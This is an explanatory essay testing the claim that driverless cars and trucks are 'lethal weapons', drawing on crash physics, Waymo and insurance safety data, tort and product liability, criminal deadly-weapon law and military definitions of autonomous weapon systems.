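# Self-Driving Vehicles, the Weapons Comparison and Liability for Dangerous Machines

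## The argument, self-driving vehicles and the basic terms of liability

A self-driving vehicle is a car, van or truck in which software steers, accelerates and brakes, using cameras, radar and other sensors to follow the road. Companies already run these vehicles with nobody at the wheel, as taxis in several American cities and as freight trucks on a few highway routes. They are as heavy and fast as vehicles driven by people, and they can kill in the same ways. But after a crash there may be no driver to blame, so lawmakers, courts and insurers have to decide who pays for the injury and what a company must show before its vehicles go on the road.

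Some people look to weapons for the answer. In January 2024 Louis Picani, who leads a New York local of the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, called driverless trucks "lethal weapons" at a press conference, according to the New York State Senate's *Harckham, Teamsters Announces New Bill Calling for Drivers on Trucks* (2024). Picani did not argue the point in steps. Spelled out, the reasoning would go roughly like this:

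1. A large vehicle at speed carries enough energy to kill.
2. Governments regulate things that can readily kill as weapons, or ought to.
3. Software now controls the vehicle, so no licensed human restrains it.
4. Therefore self-driving vehicles belong in the weapons category.

Premises 1 and 2 alone imply that every family car is a weapon, and so is a 40-ton truck with a careful driver. Hardly anyone accepts that. So a person who wants the conclusion to apply only to self-driving vehicles must rely heavily on premise 3 and hold that an ordinary car is not a weapon because it has a licensed driver, and becomes one when the driver is removed. Lorena Gonzalez, head of the California Labor Federation, came close to saying this when she objected to "a 10,000-pound vehicle out there without a human safety net", as the magazine Reason (2023) reported.

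The conclusion has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, self-driving vehicles should come under weapons law itself, either the statutes on who may make, sell, own and carry arms or the military rules on autonomous weapon systems (weapon systems that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention). This position is hard to find in print. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) says flatly that autonomous cars are not such systems. Even when an insurgent rams a car into a military gate, the paper prefers to describe the car as "being used as" such a system.

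On the weak reading, the vehicles stay outside weapons law, and governments use other means to control them about as strictly as weapons. Picani's allies were asking for a fairly mild version of this. They were promoting a bill from State Senator Pete Harckham that would require a licensed driver behind the wheel of any autonomous vehicle of 10,000 pounds or more. Harckham also said openly that the bill would protect jobs. An objection that defeats the strong reading, such as that no statute defines a car as a weapon, may not affect the weak one.

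Premise 1 depends on what counts as a hazard, meaning a property such as mass in motion that can cause harm, and on how far a hazard differs from a risk, which also includes how likely the harm is. Premise 2 depends on what legislators and courts mean by a weapon. It must also account for two American doctrines that treat lethal things strictly without classing them as weapons. Under dangerous instrumentality, mainly a Florida rule, a car's owner is liable for the negligence of anyone allowed to drive it. The doctrine of abnormally dangerous activity covers uncommon activities, such as blasting, that remain highly risky however careful people are.

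Premise 3 depends on what it means for a machine to be autonomous. It also depends on whether a driverless truck is more like dangerous equipment, whose physical danger an operator manages, or a dangerous system, whose danger lies in how machine, software, people and procedures interact. The conclusion is about regulatory category, meaning which body of rules applies. Assessing the weak reading also requires looking at the law of defects, the flaws that make a product's maker liable, because that law may already provide some of the control that supporters of the reading want.

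### Driver assistance and automated driving

People use "self-driving" for two different things, and premise 3 is true of only one. The usual way to separate them is a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

| SAE level | What the vehicle does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives, with help |
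| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road and remains the driver |
| 3 | Drives within set conditions | May look away, but must take over on a signal |
| 4 | Drives within set conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong | Has no duty to take over |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Has no duty to take over |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving, and the hardware and software that do it are called an automated driving system. The level numbers in older American writing can be misleading because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, had its own scale in 2013 that stopped at level 4.

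Joshua Brown's death in May 2016 is the standard example of driver assistance going wrong. Brown was using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, on a Florida highway when a truck crossed the lane ahead. The car did not stop, and hit the truck at 74 mph. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, a 2018 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Autopilot was on for 37 and a half minutes of the 40-minute trip, and that Brown's hands were off the wheel for 37 of those minutes. He touched it eight times, in response to warnings. NHTSA concluded that Brown was partly at fault, since a driver who was looking would have seen the truck. Premise 3 does not describe this crash, because a licensed human was in the car to restrain it. The crash does suggest, though, that a human in the seat can be a weaker safeguard than Gonzalez's phrase implies.

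One example of automated driving is the taxi service run by Waymo, a sister company of Google. A passenger orders a car by phone, it arrives with the driver's seat empty, and the passenger has no more to do with the driving than in any other taxi. This is Level 4 automation because the cars drive only in areas the company has chosen. Premise 3, at least, fits this case.

### Where driverless vehicles operate

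Waymo no longer operates on an experimental scale. By September 2026 its service covered 14 US cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a car. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state figures to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, about 51,000 a day.

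Tesla runs robotaxis in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. Its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still carry supervising drivers because California's rules require them. The fleet in Austin and Dallas includes the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. In November, Tesla began selling the Cybercab to selected customers, according to Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026). A Cybercab's owner could not drive it even in an emergency, which matters for some of the liability questions below.

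Trucks are further behind. Four companies (Gatik, Kodiak, Aurora and Bot Auto) had begun hauling some freight without drivers by June 2026, according to *Driverless trucks can save lives on America's roads* (Black, 2026). Aurora has 10 driverless routes across the southern United States, according to *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026). Kodiak plans to start driverless long-haul service by the end of the year. In September it reported that its safety case, the documented argument that the trucks are safe enough to launch, was 93% complete, according to *Kodiak* (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026). California issued its first permits to test autonomous trucks only in August, days after the Teamsters sued to repeal the rules that allow the tests, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026).

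*The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's autonomous trucks had driven 440,000 miles by June, while Hubbard puts Waymo's mileage in California at 33.3 million in the third quarter alone. Premise 1 is most persuasive for heavy trucks, but they have the smallest record to check it against.

The same California figures complicate premise 3 a little, because they show that humans are still involved. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times that quarter, about 4 times for every 100 rides. But Hubbard describes these as stops at which the remote team helps a car, and someone who helps a stopped car is presumably not the restraint Gonzalez had in mind.

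### One crash and four kinds of liability

Suppose a crash involves no self-driving software. A bakery's delivery driver looks down at a phone, runs a red light and hits a cyclist, breaking the cyclist's leg. The cyclist has medical bills and lost wages. Tort law, the part of civil law that deals with injuries people cause one another, determines whether someone else must cover these losses.

The obvious claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The cyclist must show that the driver owed other road users a duty of care, that the driver breached it, that the breach caused the crash and that the crash caused a loss. Here the driver's use of a phone largely establishes negligence. If the driver had been watching the road and had blacked out without warning, the claim would probably fail, and the cyclist would have to pay the bills.

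Strict liability does not require proof that the defendant was careless. Under this rule, the cyclist would need to show only that the van hit her and that she was hurt, and the blackout would be no excuse. American courts do not ordinarily apply strict liability to driving. They keep it for a few settings, including abnormally dangerous activities and many claims about defective products.

The driver may not have much money, so the cyclist's lawyer will look at the bakery. An employer is liable for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing careless. This is vicarious liability, and it rests on the driver's own wrong: if the driver blacked out without warning, there was no negligence for the bakery to answer for. A claim that the bakery was itself careless, say because it hired someone with a suspended license, is a separate matter. Liability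 can reach further back than the employer. The US Supreme Court has decided that freight brokers, the firms that match cargo with trucking companies, can be liable for crashes by the carriers they book, and the biggest of them recently lost a $604 million suit, according to Fong (2026), in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?*

Now suppose the driver saw the light and braked, but the brakes failed because the factory had fitted a cracked hose. Nobody at the bakery was careless, so the claim is against the van's maker under product liability, which covers injuries caused by defective products. The defect can be in how a particular unit was built, in the design, or in the warnings. A cracked hose is a manufacturing defect, and the maker must pay for the harm even if it "exercised all possible care", according to an influential summary of American tort law quoted in a 2014 paper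 from Brookings, a Washington research institute. The victim need not have bought the product. The paper's example is a passenger hurt in a friend's car. Under the 1998 version of the summary, claims about designs and warnings depend on whether the maker could have foreseen the risk, which brings them closer to negligence.

Finally, suppose an automated driving system runs the red light. The passenger is not driving and, in a Cybercab, has no brake to press. There is no driver to sue for negligence, so the vicarious claim that depends on a driver's negligence fails too. The cyclist can still allege a defect, or carelessness by the operating company, for instance in maintaining the car or sending it out in weather it could not handle. But a software defect is harder to prove than a cracked hose. After Brown's crash, federal investigators established that the car had failed to detect the truck,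 but could not establish why. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 deals with part of this problem by requiring the insurer of a car that was driving itself to pay the victim. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible.

### Regulation before harm, liability after it

All four kinds of liability begin with an injury, but regulation does not require one. A police officer could fine the bakery's driver for running the same light at three in the morning on an empty street, though no tort claim would follow because nobody was hurt. Regulators write rules for whole classes of conduct (driving licenses, vehicle safety standards, permits to test a truck) and can stop a person or company that has never harmed anyone. A liability case concerns one injury, the victim has to bring it, and it normally ends in a payment of money. Liability still influences conduct in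 advance, since a company that expects to pay for crashes has a reason to prevent them.

The two overlap in practice. Breaking a traffic rule is strong evidence of negligence, but obeying every rule is usually not a complete defense. Recalls fall between the two, because NHTSA investigates possible defects and oversees repairs to vehicles already on the road, whether or not anyone has sued.

Sources disagree about how much to rely on liability after a crash and how much on checks beforehand. Brookings argued in 2014 that half a century of product-liability cases already gave makers of autonomous vehicles very strong incentives to build them safely, and that broad new liability statutes to protect those makers were unnecessary. An essay in Issues in Science and Technology is much more critical of waiting for crashes. It points out that software companies are used to releasing a product and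 fixing it later, which is much less tolerable when the software controls two tons of metal at 70 mph. It also describes how badly the early investigations of Brown's death went. The Florida Highway Patrol blamed the truck driver, NHTSA then blamed Brown as well, and only a third investigation treated the software as something that needed explaining. Brookings's argument depends on victims being able to prove what went wrong. If trained investigators with Tesla's cooperation could not fully do so, an injured cyclist's lawyer will struggle, which seems a fair reason to want some of the checking done beforehand.

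Weapons law mostly regulates in advance, through rules on who may buy, keep or carry a gun. On the strong reading, the argument is therefore a demand for regulation, while on the weak reading it could be a demand for regulation or liability. A rule that every heavy truck must carry a licensed driver would keep driverless trucks off the road, whereas strict liability for their crashes would let any company run them if it could pay for the harm. Weapon status would not by itself mean heavier liability in the United States, where a federal statute of 2005 shields gun makers from most suits over criminals' use of their guns.

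## Hazard: what mass and speed show about danger

Premise 1 of the weapons argument is that a large vehicle at speed carries enough energy to kill. A moving object's energy in joules is ½mv², where m is its mass in kilograms and v is its speed in meters per second. A 2,000 kg car at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) has ½ × 2,000 × 13.4², or about 180,000 joules (180 kJ). At 65 mph, the same car has about 840 kJ, nearly five times the energy at a little over twice the speed, because energy increases with the square of speed. The car also needs nearly five times the distance to brake to a halt.

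| Moving object | Mass | Speed | Kinetic energy | Momentum (mass × velocity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pistol bullet | 8 g | 360 m/s | 0.5 kJ | 3 kg·m/s |
| City bus at walking pace | 12,000 kg | 3 mph | 11 kJ | 16,000 kg·m/s |
| Car in town | 2,000 kg | 30 mph | 180 kJ | 27,000 kg·m/s |
| City bus in traffic | 12,000 kg | 20 mph | 480 kJ | 107,000 kg·m/s |
| Car on a highway | 2,000 kg | 65 mph | 840 kJ | 58,000 kg·m/s |
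| Loaded truck on a highway | 36,000 kg | 65 mph | 15,000 kJ (15 MJ) | 1,000,000 kg·m/s |

So premise 1 is true by a wide margin, but kinetic energy is a poor guide to how dangerous something is. A city bus in traffic has about 900 times the kinetic energy of a pistol bullet. At walking pace it still has about 20 times as much, yet almost anyone would rather be bumped by the bus than shot.

The danger depends on how much energy reaches the body, and where. A pistol bullet spends most of its energy inside the person, along a narrow track. By contrast, if a car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 30 mph and the pedestrian ends up moving along with it, conservation of momentum means the car slows only to about 29 mph and keeps 93% of its energy. The pedestrian goes from almost nothing to 29 mph in a fraction of a second. Replacing the car with a 36,000 kg truck raises the pedestrian's change in speed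 by only about 1 mph. For someone on foot, the speed of the impact matters far more than the vehicle's weight, although a truck's tall, flat front or its wheels can make it worse in other ways.

Weight matters much more to people in other vehicles. Suppose the truck hits a stationary car at 65 mph and the two lock together. Both then move at about 62 mph, so the people in the car speed up by about 62 mph while the truck driver slows by about 3. Engineers call this change in speed delta-v, and Waymo describes it as one of the most important predictors of injury when vehicles collide. For this kind of crash, the physics supports Harckham's decision to aim his bill at heavy vehicles.

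### Impact speed and pedestrian deaths

Schmucker, Beirau and colleagues (2010), in *Real-world car-to-pedestrian-crash data from an urban centre*, followed 37 pedestrians hit by cars in Berlin, using evidence from the scene, clinical records and interviews. The cars were going 49.5 km/h (31 mph) on average at impact. Nine of the pedestrians (24%) died, too few to show how the risk changes with speed.

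Published estimates of a pedestrian's risk of death at a given speed disagree. *Effect of reducing the posted speed limit to 30 km per hour*, a study of pedestrian collisions in Toronto, cites figures that put the risk at 10% at 30 km/h (19 mph), 50% at 40 to 45 km/h and more than 80% at 50 km/h. It also cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) that puts the risk at 30 km/h at only 5%. The Berlin result is hard to reconcile with the figure for 50 km/h. Sampling probably explains part of the gap, since police and hospital records tend to miss pedestrians who get up and walk away, which makes every speed look deadlier than it is.

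The estimates agree more closely on how risk changes with speed. According to *A Study on Influence of Minivan Front-End Design and Impact Velocity*, the risk rises sharply between 20 and 50 km/h, and about 90% of impacts between cars and pedestrians happen below 50 km/h. Most of these collisions therefore happen at speeds where a difference of a few km/h changes the risk most.

Impact speed also depends on how quickly the driver or computer reacts, even when the car's mass and initial speed are the same. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 meters ahead of a car doing 50 km/h that can brake at 7 meters per second squared. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 21 of those meters before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 42 km/h. A driver or computer that reacts in half a second stops with about 4 meters to spare.

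### Hazard and risk

The energy in the table is a hazard. The risk is how likely that energy is to hurt someone, combined with how badly. The usual measure of risk on the roads is deaths or injuries per mile. Vehicles can rank quite differently on hazard and risk. A motorcycle has a fraction of a car's mass, yet *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organization RAND, puts motorcycle deaths at about 23 per 100 million miles, some 20 times the rate for all vehicles. Most of those killed are riders, who have little around them to absorb a crash.

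Premise 1 is about hazard, and it applies to every car, whether a person or software is driving. Automation does not change a car's mass, and it changes the speed only if the software keeps to limits that people ignore. It mainly changes the probability of a crash. Alcohol also changes that probability without changing the car's mass, and the law treats drunk driving as a separate wrong because it makes a crash more likely.

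The hazard from a vehicle's mass and speed can be reduced no matter who drives it. InDaily (2015), an Australian news site, reported a comment that a driverless bus would be very dangerous to be near, because braking by hitting a person is gentler on its passengers than braking by hitting a wall, but that "you can fix all of these issues just by slowing the machine down". Speed limits, weight limits and special licenses for heavy trucks also address the hazard itself, and some American courts have cited a car's weight and speed as reasons to make its owner pay for a crash. These concerns apply to all vehicles, so to single out self-driving ones, a supporter of the weapons argument needs evidence that they crash more often or more severely.

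### Crash rates of driverless cars

The largest set of figures comes from Waymo, which has an interest in them. Its September 2026 release covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo counts its crashes regardless of fault, using the reports that NHTSA requires from companies running automated vehicles. It compares its cars with human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and weights the human crash rate toward the neighborhoods where its own cars drive most.

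| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The bottom row represents about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent than for human drivers, and crashes that injured cyclists were 86% less frequent.

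Waymo raises the human injury rate in the top row because many people never report a crash to the police. It assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the gap would still be large, at about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the other two rows, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. The result has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which reviews the earlier studies, reports that Waymo's researchers had already found an injury rate 80% below the human one at 7.1 million miles.

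The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the vehicle hadn't carried expensive sensors and a company's name. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no driver. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas and years. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers.

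The results varied by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, it was 3% above. The researchers acknowledge that the judgments about what people would report are subjective. The mileage still comes from Waymo, because no national rule requires companies to publish it, and other companies release very limited figures or none. The study therefore has no rate for Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, although Cruise's cars had 41 such crashes with no driver.

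Two features of the data affect how widely the result applies. First, about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt, which lowers the injury rate even if the cars drive no better. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its airbag figures show a similar gap. Second, none of the 64 crashes happened on a road with a limit above 45 mph, while about 20% of the human drivers' crashes did, even after the researchers excluded freeways. The data therefore provide the least evidence about high-speed crashes, which involve the most energy.

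Insurance claims provide a check that does not rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, which found that Waymo's vehicles had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so Waymo's advantage is not mainly due to newer vehicles.

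### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a large fleet tells us little about them. Suppose a fleet kills at a rate of F deaths per mile. Its chance of driving n miles with no death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which for a tiny F is almost exactly e^(−Fn). To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below F, that chance must be no greater than 1 − C. Solving for n gives:

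miles = −ln(1 − C) / F

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0. Kalra and Paddock divided this by the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives about 275 million miles. To reach that confidence, the fleet must drive about three times the distance over which human drivers average one death, without killing anyone. At the 2024 rate of 1.20, the required distance would be 250 million miles.

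Waymo's 271.3 million miles are in that range, but the formula applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo does not publish deaths separately because, it says, it has too few miles. It includes them in the "serious injury or death" row, so anywhere from none to all of those roughly three crashes were fatal. There may also be deaths among the cases for which Waymo has not yet obtained a police report.

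Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles to the end of 2024. Human drivers in the same places were involved in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, a human fleet would average about 1.1 over the same distance and would have a chance of e^(−1.1), or about one in three, of having none.

Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes far more miles once it has had some deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below the human one, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Waymo's cars drove more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

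Young (2020) objected in *Automated Driving System Safety* that such figures rest on a statistical distribution that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection matters most if the vehicles are much safer than people. RAND's formula implies that about 177 million miles would be enough to show an 80% improvement. That cannot be right, because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million. An exact calculation using the Poisson distribution, which suits rare events, gives about 580 million. If Waymo's cars are that much less deadly, the company could drive enough miles to show it within a couple of years.

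Indirect evidence comes from Waymo, which reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo was testing its own product, and simulated road users may not behave like real ones.

There is very little data on how often self-driving heavy trucks kill people. Even if no one died in the 440,000 miles Aurora's trucks had driven by June, the same formula would rule out only death rates above about 680 per 100 million miles, more than 600 times the human average.

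### Sparrow and Howard's case against human drivers

If automated vehicles turn out to be safer than human drivers, the argument from risk starts to count against human driving. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard made this case in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, a 2017 paper that Monash University (2018) attached to a submission to Australia's National Transport Commission. They agree that selling driverless vehicles is unethical as long as the vehicles are no safer than human drivers. But they argue that people have a much weaker right to endanger others than to endanger themselves, and that the public supports drunk-driving laws because it resents drivers who add needless risk. Once a car would put third parties at less risk by driving itself, a person who takes the wheel adds needless risk in the same way. Sparrow and Howard call such a driver "the moral equivalent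 of a drunk robot" and conclude that the law should eventually forbid such driving.

They expect courts and insurers to push in this direction before legislators do. Someone injured by a driver who had switched off a safer automated system could sue that driver for negligence, or sue the manufacturer for providing a steering wheel at all. Insurance would also cost less for owners who gave up the ability to drive the car themselves.

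Speed limiters are an awkward precedent for the argument, because they would save many lives and most countries still have not required them. Sparrow and Howard reply that a limiter takes something away from the driver, while automation frees people from a chore, so the public will have less sympathy for those who refuse it. That may be true of commuters, but it is less convincing for people who enjoy driving. In any case, it is a prediction about what voters will accept and does not show that a ban would be fair.

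A more serious objection is that a vehicle could be safer than the average driver and still more dangerous than most drivers, because a small group of young or reckless drivers causes most road deaths. Careful drivers could then say that the drunk-robot comparison does not apply to them. Sparrow and Howard concede the point in principle, but they answer that the gap between the average and the best driver will close quickly, and that governments should in the meantime choose whatever saves the most lives.

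Current figures suggest the careful driver has a weaker defense than this objection implies, at least on city streets. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for them. But RAND reported alcohol in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If serious-injury crashes followed the same pattern and the three groups did not overlap, removing all of these crashes would cut the human total from 58 to about 27, compared with Waymo's 3. Police surely miss some distraction, but they would have to miss a great deal to close that gap.

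Sparrow and Howard also expect the change to be slow. They think a law is more likely to cover only new vehicles, or to forbid manual driving in cars that can drive themselves, because cars last a decade or more and many owners are attached to theirs. While automated and manually driven cars share the road, people may learn to cut in front of the automated ones, or to step off the curb, because they know those cars will yield.

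The comparison also has to be made road by road. Waymo's results might eventually support restricting human drivers in central Phoenix, but they give no reason to restrict a trucker on an interstate, since Waymo's figures leave out freeways and its vehicles are cars. Nor do the results refute Picani, who was talking about trucks. At most, they undercut the general claim that a vehicle is more dangerous without a human driver.

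## Weapon: how criminal, firearms and military law define it

Premise 2 of the weapons argument claims that governments regulate as weapons things that can readily kill, and that they ought to. The first claim is mostly wrong. Ladders, swimming pools and prescription opioids kill thousands of Americans every year, but no statute classes them as weapons for that reason. Legal definitions of a weapon usually depend on whether someone designed the object to hurt people or on how someone used it on a particular occasion.

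The Texas penal code defines a deadly weapon by its design or its use. The design clause covers firearms and anything "manifestly designed, made, or adapted" to kill or seriously injure. The use clause covers anything capable of doing so in the way a person uses it or intends to use it. An ordinary car never meets the design clause, and it meets the use clause only on the occasion when someone uses it that way. Neither clause therefore supports the argument that self-driving cars are weapons as a class.

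### Deadly weapons in criminal law

Many state definitions of a deadly weapon resemble the one in the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962 as a model for legislatures. Under the code, any firearm is a deadly weapon, and so is any other object or substance that, "in the manner it is used or is intended to be used", is known to be capable of causing death or serious injury. The label mainly affects how serious a charge is. Hurting someone on purpose is ordinarily simple assault under the code, but doing it with a deadly weapon is aggravated assault.

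Courts have readily applied such definitions to drivers who attack people. In *Commonwealth v. Buterbaugh* (2014), a Pennsylvania appeals court counted a pickup truck as a deadly weapon in sentencing a driver who had run a man down. A California appeals court went further in *People v. Russell* (2005), upholding Russell's conviction for assault with a deadly weapon for pushing a man into the path of an oncoming car. Russell had never been in the car and its driver had done nothing wrong, so the car counted as a weapon only because of how Russell used it.

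Careless driving is harder to classify. Read literally, the definition of a deadly weapon covers a car whose driver runs a red light at 40 mph, because a car used that way is known to be capable of killing. The Model Penal Code also makes it assault to injure someone negligently with a deadly weapon. On the literal reading, the bakery driver who hit the cyclist while looking at a phone would be guilty of assault, and so would almost anyone who injured somebody through bad driving.

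Texas courts accept much of that reading. In *Tyra v. State* (1995), the state's highest criminal court upheld a finding that a drunk driver who killed someone had used a deadly weapon, although the driver had not meant to hurt anyone. But even in Texas, a car that hits a person is not automatically a deadly weapon. In *Couthren v. State* (2019), the same court threw out a similar finding against a drunk driver who had hit a pedestrian, because there was too little evidence of reckless or dangerous driving.

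Federal sentencing rules are narrower. Their commentary treats a car, a chair or an ice pick as a dangerous weapon when someone involves it in a crime with intent to injure. In *United States v. Dayea* (1994), the federal appeals court for the western states refused to treat a drunk driver's car as a dangerous weapon because the driver had no such intent. This seems the better rule. The heavier punishment that *Tyra* gives drunk drivers who kill may well be deserved, but a legislature could achieve it by raising the penalty for drunk driving.

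Germany's criminal code increases the penalty for injuring someone by means of a weapon "or another dangerous implement", so a car can be covered without being a weapon. The Federal Court of Justice has limited this provision. If a driver rams a cyclist and the fall causes the injuries, not the impact of the car, the driver has not caused them by means of the implement.

Arizona prosecutors applied this kind of label after a crash involving driving software. In March 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Its sensors had detected her several seconds before the crash, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. A grand jury indicted the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide with a dangerous instrument, meaning the Volvo. Vasquez pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment,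 so no trial jury considered the label. The label also depended on someone being in the car whom prosecutors could describe as using it. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat has no such person, and it is unclear whether prosecutors could say that the company was "using" the car in the relevant sense.

### Firearms and destructive devices

Federal firearms law relies much more on design. The Gun Control Act of 1968 defines a firearm as "any weapon" that will expel a projectile by the action of an explosive, is designed to do so, or can readily be converted to do so. The term also covers the frame or receiver of such a weapon, silencers and destructive devices. A jammed pistol is still a firearm because it is designed to fire. A car falls outside the definition because it does not expel projectiles and is not designed to.

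The statutory category "destructive device" covers bombs, grenades, mines, larger rockets and missiles, and most guns with a bore of more than half an inch. It excludes any device "neither designed nor redesigned for use as a weapon", and any weapon redesigned for signaling, throwing lines or similar purposes. A truck bomb is a destructive device because of the bomb, regardless of the truck's weight.

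Airbags show how much the exclusion matters. Many inflate by burning a chemical propellant inside a metal canister. In millions of inflators made by the Japanese company Takata, the propellant broke down with age, and some canisters burst and sprayed metal fragments into drivers and passengers, killing more than two dozen people in the United States. A bursting inflator is much like a grenade, but nobody designed it as a weapon, and the government dealt with it through the largest vehicle recall in American history.

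The federal statute that bans dangerous weapons from federal buildings comes close to defining weapons by their capacity to kill. Its definition includes any device or instrument "readily capable of" causing death or serious injury, apart from small pocket knives. Taken literally, that covers fire extinguishers. But the statute exempts weapons that people carry for lawful purposes, so purpose still matters.

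### Autonomous weapon systems in military law

Military lawyers have to decide what a weapon is before a new one reaches soldiers. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances, but the protocol does not define "weapon". The United States has not joined it but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09* (2023) requires legal reviews of autonomous weapon systems. Most such systems also need approval from three senior officials at two points, before formal development and before troops receive them.

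The US Department of Defense defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. The 2012 version of the definition had "human operator". The 2023 version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, so the change makes little difference.

The directive's exclusions matter more to the weapons argument than its definition. It does not apply to "unarmed platforms", whether autonomous or semi-autonomous. The Pentagon therefore does not treat an unarmed army supply truck that drives itself as an autonomous weapon, even if it weighs as much as one of Aurora's freight trucks. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) similarly describes lethal autonomous weapon systems as ones that identify a target and attack it with "an onboard weapon system", and adds that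 American policy does not prohibit them.

This policy may change. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* took the order to imply a reassessment of earlier limits. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. Neither the order nor Tan's proposal suggests that the Pentagon wants to count unarmed vehicles as weapons.

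The other main definition comes from a group of government experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon combined with "technological components" that work with it. Together they must be able to identify, select and engage a target in a way that kills, without intervention by a human operator. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, sets out the wording and its history.

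A supporter of premise 2 could find some encouragement in what the group's chair told delegates just before they adopted the text. The chair said the group had considered and rejected proposals to make the characterization depend on what a system was designed for. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing", the chair said, according to a United Nations transcript. A driverless car can already identify a pedestrian, and with altered software it could presumably chase one.

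But the capability test applies to a combination that already includes at least one weapon, and neither paragraph 25 nor Article 36 defines "weapon". To bring a robotaxi under paragraph 25, a person would first have to show that the car itself is a weapon, which is the point in dispute.

Earlier drafts, including the group's *Rolling Text* (2025), required the weapon and the other components to be "functionally integrated", but the adopted text only requires them to operate together. Sari argues that, read literally, the adopted text could cover parts of a sensor network merely because they can feed information to an autonomous weapon, and that those parts might then need an Article 36 review. On that reading, a driverless car whose cameras sent data to a military targeting network could become part of a weapon system because of its link to someone else's weapon, as could a security camera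 with the same link.

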